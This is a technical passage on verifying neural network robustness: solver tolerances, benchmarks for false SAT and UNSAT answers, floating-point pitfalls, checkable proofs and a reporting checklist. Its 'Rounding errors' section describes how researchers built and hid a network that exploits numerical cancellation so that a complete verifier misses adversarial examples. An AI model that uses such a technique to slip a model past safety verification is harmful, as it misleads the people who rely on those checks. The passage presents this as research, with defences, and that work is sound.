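Less visible are the solver's tolerances on the constraints. Solvers accept a 0/1 variable that is almost a whole number, and the big-M encoding multiplies the small remainder by the bounds on the unit's input. Suppose the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1. The constraint y ≤ v − l(1 − p) then lets an active unit output 0.00001 × |l| more than its input. If l is −10,000, the excess is 0.1. Here is the effect on the running example when unit *a* has tight bounds and unit *b* has increasingly loose ones:

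| Bounds on b's input | Smallest distance the program allows | B's true logit at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 1 | 0.7143 | 3.9999 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.711 | 3.98 |
| −10,000 to 10,000 | 0.686 | 3.8 |
| −100,000 to 100,000 | 0.333 | 2 |

The bounds in every row are valid, and all four rows would give 5/7 in exact arithmetic. A forward pass exposes the error, because B's logit should be 4. One remedy is to tighten the bounds. Another is to fix every 0/1 variable at its rounded value and solve the remaining linear program, which gives the nearest adversarial point for those ReLU phases, if there is one.

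The solver also allows small violations of each constraint, including the one that requires the wrong label to win. An error of 0.000001 in the margin changes the distance by that error divided by the rate at which the margin falls. In the running example the rate is 7, so the effect is negligible. If the margin fell by only 0.001 per unit of distance, the same error would shift the answer by 0.001, which equals the bisection tolerance.

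These tolerances let the solver accept extra points, so by themselves they make the computed distance too small. The lower bound stays valid, but the example the solver returns may not be adversarial. Rounding errors inside the solver can make the distance too small or too large, and may cause it to miss a real adversarial example.

Finally, the network in the proof can differ from the one in use. Verifiers usually model the network with real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after every operation, and its result can depend on the order of the additions. As a result, the same image can get different labels on two machines. The remedy is to test the adversarial example on the deployed program and to prove safety with some margin.

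### VeriStress-GT: queries with known answers

Most verification benchmarks don't include the correct answers. If one verifier returns UNSAT and the others time out, nobody can tell whether the UNSAT is right. In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues released VeriStress-GT, a program that generates queries whose answers are known in advance. They used it to test five verifiers on 225 queries, all with UNSAT as the correct answer.

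For 31 of the queries, the radius was set to between 0.5 and 0.9999 times a small ReLU network's exact L-infinity radius, computed with a mixed-integer program. The verifiers ran on a 32-core server with a limit of 600 seconds per query. The average times count each timeout as 600 seconds.

| Verifier | Correct, out of 31 | Average time | False SATs, out of all 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s | 2 |
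| nnenum | 24 | 136 s | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s | 0 |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s | 5 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s | 0 |

Several verifiers returned SAT at 0.999 times the exact radius, where no counterexample should exist. If the exact radius were 0.04, the queried radius would be only 0.00004 smaller. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false SATs to numerical tolerances, but they count them only over the whole set, so it is unclear how many came from the 31 exact-radius queries. In most of the other failures, the verifier did not resolve the query. PyRAT must have stopped before the time limit on most of its 12 unsolved queries, because 12 timeouts alone would have raised its average above 230 seconds.

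A separate test used radii larger than the exact one, where the answer should be SAT, and exposed a bug in one verifier, which the paper does not name. A query about whether any wrong label can win is a list of alternatives, such as "8 wins or 9 wins", and is SAT if at least one is possible. With a certain preprocessing step switched on, the verifier returned the result for only the last alternative. If 9 could win but 8 could not, and 8 came last, it wrongly returned UNSAT.

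Such a bug could badly distort a minimal distance. For the picture of a 7 in the MIPVerify tutorial, the nearest 9 is at 0.046 and the nearest 8 at 0.104. A verifier that checked 9 and then 8, and kept only the second result, would return UNSAT at every radius between those two values. Bisection would settle near 0.104, more than twice the true distance. The developers have since corrected the code, which now returns SAT as soon as one alternative is possible and UNSAT only after ruling out all of them.

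VeriStress-GT's exact radii come from a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic, so the radii may be slightly wrong. Troxell and colleagues treat them as exact but don't report the solver, tolerance or optimality gap. This matters most for queries at 0.9999 times the radius, where an optimality gap of 0.01 percent could make the label wrong, and little for queries at 0.5 or 0.9 times the radius. Loose integrality tolerances would not make the label wrong, because they make the computed radius too small and the query even safer. If a verifier returns SAT and the label disagrees, evaluating the returned point in exact arithmetic would show whether the label or the verifier is wrong.

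The rest of the benchmark partly answers the objection. For 172 of the 225 queries, a proof on paper establishes the label without a solver. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to 2γ, for some γ > 0, so at least one unit in each pair outputs γ or more. The correct label's logit is the minimum, over all pairs, of the larger output in the pair, so it is at least γ, while every other logit is zero. A verifier that bounds each unit separately may fail to prove this, because either unit can be zero on its own. The remaining 22 queries use polynomial networks, and their labels are less certain than the paper implies by calling them proven. A numerical search from 50 random starting points found no decision boundary inside the ball, but such a search can miss one.

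When a ball's radius is larger than the exact radius, the ball contains a known adversarial example. Running the network on that example confirms that an UNSAT answer is wrong, so the bug does not depend on the radii being exact.

### Rounding errors that hide adversarial examples

Computers usually store real numbers with about 7 significant digits (single precision) or 16 (double precision). In double precision, adding 1 to 10²⁰ leaves 10²⁰ unchanged, so (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1.

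Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that exploits this. In it, two huge terms cancel and leave a small signal that decides the label. When the network runs, it adds the numbers in an order that preserves the signal, but the solver's calculation loses it. They tested MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of the network, and it missed the adversarial examples in every version, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

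They then hid the same mechanism in a digit classifier, so that a slight change to one corner pixel switched the predicted digit. Every test image was now either misclassified or had an adversarial example within 0.1, but MIPVerify reported this for only 4.38 percent of them, the same figure as for the unaltered network.

Zombori and colleagues defended against this attack by adding random noise to each weight, at most a billionth of the weight's size, which upset the exact cancellation. The noise permanently disabled the hidden mechanism about half the time. When the mechanism survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The noise did not change the original classifier's accuracy or verification results. Repeating a verification with slightly perturbed weights is therefore a reasonable check on a network from an untrusted source, though the researchers expect that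 other numerical attacks are possible.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verification can also fail for an honestly trained network. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe, found the point in the ball where the margin was smallest, and tried tiny random changes to that point. Rounding errors were sometimes enough to change the label. They tested 32 digits and 32 colour photographs on five implementations of the same convolution operation, and found adversarial examples that MIPVerify had ruled out in 82 of the 320 cases.

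The implementation based on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four failed in 8 to 18 cases each. A distance can therefore be right for one installation of a network and slightly wrong for another. The 238 remaining cases are weak evidence of safety, because in some of them the verifier ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary.

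Jia and Rinard had to choose their images carefully to get margins this close to zero. A search for the minimal distortion produces such margins for every image, because it moves the radius to the point where the smallest margin reaches zero. The resulting error in the distance is usually tiny, but a claim that the network is safe right up to that distance may be false for the deployed program.

For an ordinary network, claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verified one helps guard against rounding errors because it leaves a positive margin. In Jia and Rinard's experiments, random changes never overcame a starting margin larger than about 0.0003. In the running example, the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere within radius 0.7, far more than any plausible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that a smaller radius still gives no guarantee, since a network can be built to magnify rounding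 errors, and MIPVerify had returned invalid numbers on some networks with weights removed.

### Planted counterexamples and stricter rules

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for false UNSAT answers by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept only the points that strong attacks could not find. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and any verifier that returns UNSAT for a query that contains one of them has a bug.

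The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which wrongly treated the windows of an average-pooling layer as non-overlapping. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share a library. The developers fixed the pooling error once they had the test cases. Marabou's false proofs involved networks with other nonlinear functions, and their cause remains unknown.

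None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the networks made only of ReLUs and fully connected or convolutional layers, which account for 137 of the 206 counterexamples. This is encouraging, but the verifiers also failed to settle many ordinary queries on these networks within 100 seconds, and a verifier that times out cannot return a false proof.

The 2025 verification competition included SoundnessBench, and Kaulen and colleagues note that an UNSAT answer on that benchmark probably means a bug. The competition has long discouraged guessing. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

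In 2026 the organizers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted an input that exceeded the query's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarges the region being searched, so one verifier could correctly prove the original query safe while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the limits. The input must now satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output for that input misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the verifier still receives its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another verifier's UNSAT result. The same distinction is useful in a distance search, where only an example that meets both the input limits and the output condition exactly should lower the upper end of the bracket.

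### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply evidence for an UNSAT answer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits and ends each branch with a short certificate. Each certificate lists multipliers for that branch's linear inequalities. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding the results produces an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution.

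For the running example at radius 0.7, the proof has four cases. Both inputs are at most 0.7, and the multipliers are the coefficients of x₁ and x₂.

| ReLU phases | Needed for a tie | Most that is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 | 4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.9 |
| Only a active | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | 2 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1 |
| Only b active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Neither active | 0 ≥ 4 | impossible |

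A checker needs only multiplication, addition and comparison, which it can do with exact fractions. A wrong certificate fails the check, so it does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it rounded along the way. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format of this kind that does not depend on a particular solver.

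Marabou already produces such proofs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a checker inside Marabou tests them, so the user has to trust that checker. A checker is much simpler than a verifier, so researchers can prove its code correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker for neural network verification. The main drawback is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The queries just below the minimal distortion need the most splitting, so they tend to have the longest proofs.

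Another option is to solve the whole mixed-integer program in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard expected this to be slow, and the bounds on the units would have to be exact too. An alternative that needs less computation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors can only make the verifier more conservative.

Even an exact proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. To cover the deployed network, a user can bound the rounding error in the margin and have the verifier prove that the margin exceeds this bound instead of zero. Comparing several implementations gives only an estimate of the error. A guaranteed bound requires analyzing the deployed code, and changing the convolution algorithm or the hardware may invalidate it. Networks that use only coarse, evenly spaced values avoid the problem, because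 rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes small differences between implementations.

### Checking and reporting one distance

For a single input, the following checks take little work compared with the search itself:

1. Run the returned example on the deployed program, at the deployed precision, and recompute its distance from the stored numbers. Saving it as an ordinary image file can change each pixel by up to 0.002, about 5 percent of a distance of 0.038. If the example is too close to a tie, move it slightly farther out and report the larger distance.
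2. Give a second verifier a radius slightly larger than the example's distance. The answer must be SAT, because the example is inside the ball. UNSAT indicates a bug or a mistake in the query, such as a wrong label or pixel scale.
3. Give the same verifier a radius slightly below the reported lower end. One percent is a sensible start, given the false SATs at 0.1 percent. The verifier should not share a bounding library with the first. If it returns SAT, run the new point on the network. A point that passes disproves the lower end, and one that fails leaves the check undecided. After a timeout, report the lower end as unconfirmed.
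4. Publish the whole bracket with the norm, the tolerance and the time limit, along with the valid input range, the treatment of ties and the software versions. Without the time limit, a reader cannot tell whether a wide bracket reflects a hard input or a short run.

The record for the running example could look like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting point and labels | (0, 0), from A to B |
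| Norm and valid inputs | L-infinity, all real numbers |
| Ties | Count as adversarial |
| Bracket | 0.7 to 0.715 |
| Tolerance and time limit | 0.02, no limit |
| Evidence for the upper end | At (0.715, 0.715), B's logit is 4.005 and A's is 4 |
| Evidence for the lower end | Four-case proof at radius 0.7, checked in exact fractions |
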